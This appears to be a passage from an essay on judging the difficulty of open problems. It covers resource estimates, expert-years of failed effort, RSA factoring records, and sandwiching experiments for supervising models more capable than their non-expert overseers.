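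Resource measures can't reliably rank two unsolved problems. If the estimates based on the best known methods are 80 bits for one and 120 for the other, a better method for the second could reverse the order. For many open conjectures, no one knows even an upper limit on the resources needed. A new algorithm can show that an estimate was too high, but no observation can refute the definition. The definition is most useful for explaining that size, in a family like factoring, measures the resources needed by the best method found so far.

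### Age and attention

Mathematicians often judge how hard an open problem is by how long it has gone unsolved and how many good mathematicians have tried. This gives a ranking of unsolved problems, and the order in which they are later solved is evidence of how accurate the ranking is.

Failed attempts do carry information. Suppose each expert-year of work has the same chance of success, and the average time to a solution is *T* expert-years. Then

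$$P(\text{still unsolved after } n \text{ expert-years}) = e^{-n/T}$$

If experts have spent 100 expert-years on a problem without solving it, any *T* below about 33 would make a failure that long less than 5% likely. After 500 expert-years, that threshold rises to about 167. These values are only lower limits on *T*, so the problem with 100 expert-years of failed work may still be much harder than the one with 500.

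A problem's age is a worse guide to its difficulty if we don't account for how much attention it has received. A problem that two experts have worked on for 50 years has had 100 expert-years of effort, while one that 100 experts have worked on for five years has had 500. RSA-260 and RSA-280 have been public for the same length of time, but RSA-280 takes about six times as much work to factor. RSA-260 was factored on 3 September 2026, and RSA-896, which takes more work, was factored 16 days later. Interest in the challenge had changed, as had the hardware and software for it.

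A problem that has gone decades without progress may not need decades of human work to advance. The proven limit for factoring had stood since 1992, and according to Faisal, the AI system that improved it got no human help beyond the initial prompt. The problem may still have been hard, because the system may have tried many ideas that failed.

The length of a proof is also a poor guide to how many failed attempts preceded it. People working on an open problem may even have spent some of their effort trying to prove a false statement, which adds to the attention the problem has received without bringing a solution closer.

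### Lowering the ceiling in the laboratory

None of these scales works well for the problems that matter most, so experimenters usually lower the level of human ability that a problem must exceed. People with less knowledge or time stand in for "humans", and experts determine the right answers. Cotra proposed this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the people who supervise it and that of the experts who check the outcome.

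In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants answered specialised MMLU questions without being experts, and questions about long stories without enough time to read them properly. Those who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. The experiment tested a way of improving human judgment, but the same design suits easy-to-hard training. Questions that non-experts can label reliably form the easy set, and those that only experts can answer form the hard set. The experts' labels are used only for scoring. Weaker models can replace the non-experts, but they fail on different questions than people do.

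Sandwiching makes difficulty measurable again, but the limits of non-experts differ from the limits of all experts in ways that could affect the result. Non-experts often fail because they lack textbook knowledge, and a model was probably trained on those textbooks. Training on easy questions may only teach the model to use knowledge it already has. For an open problem, the missing idea may not be in any text.

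Sandwiching experiments also rely on experts to correct non-experts' mistakes, so nobody can correct a misconception that all experts share. If a model learns such a misconception from easy labels, the experiment would score the resulting wrong answers as correct.

The design also requires experts who are better than the model, and they are becoming harder to find. On the Dutch puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored the three human answers combined, so those people could not have served as the experts. The answer key could have been used instead, because the puzzle makers started from the answers.
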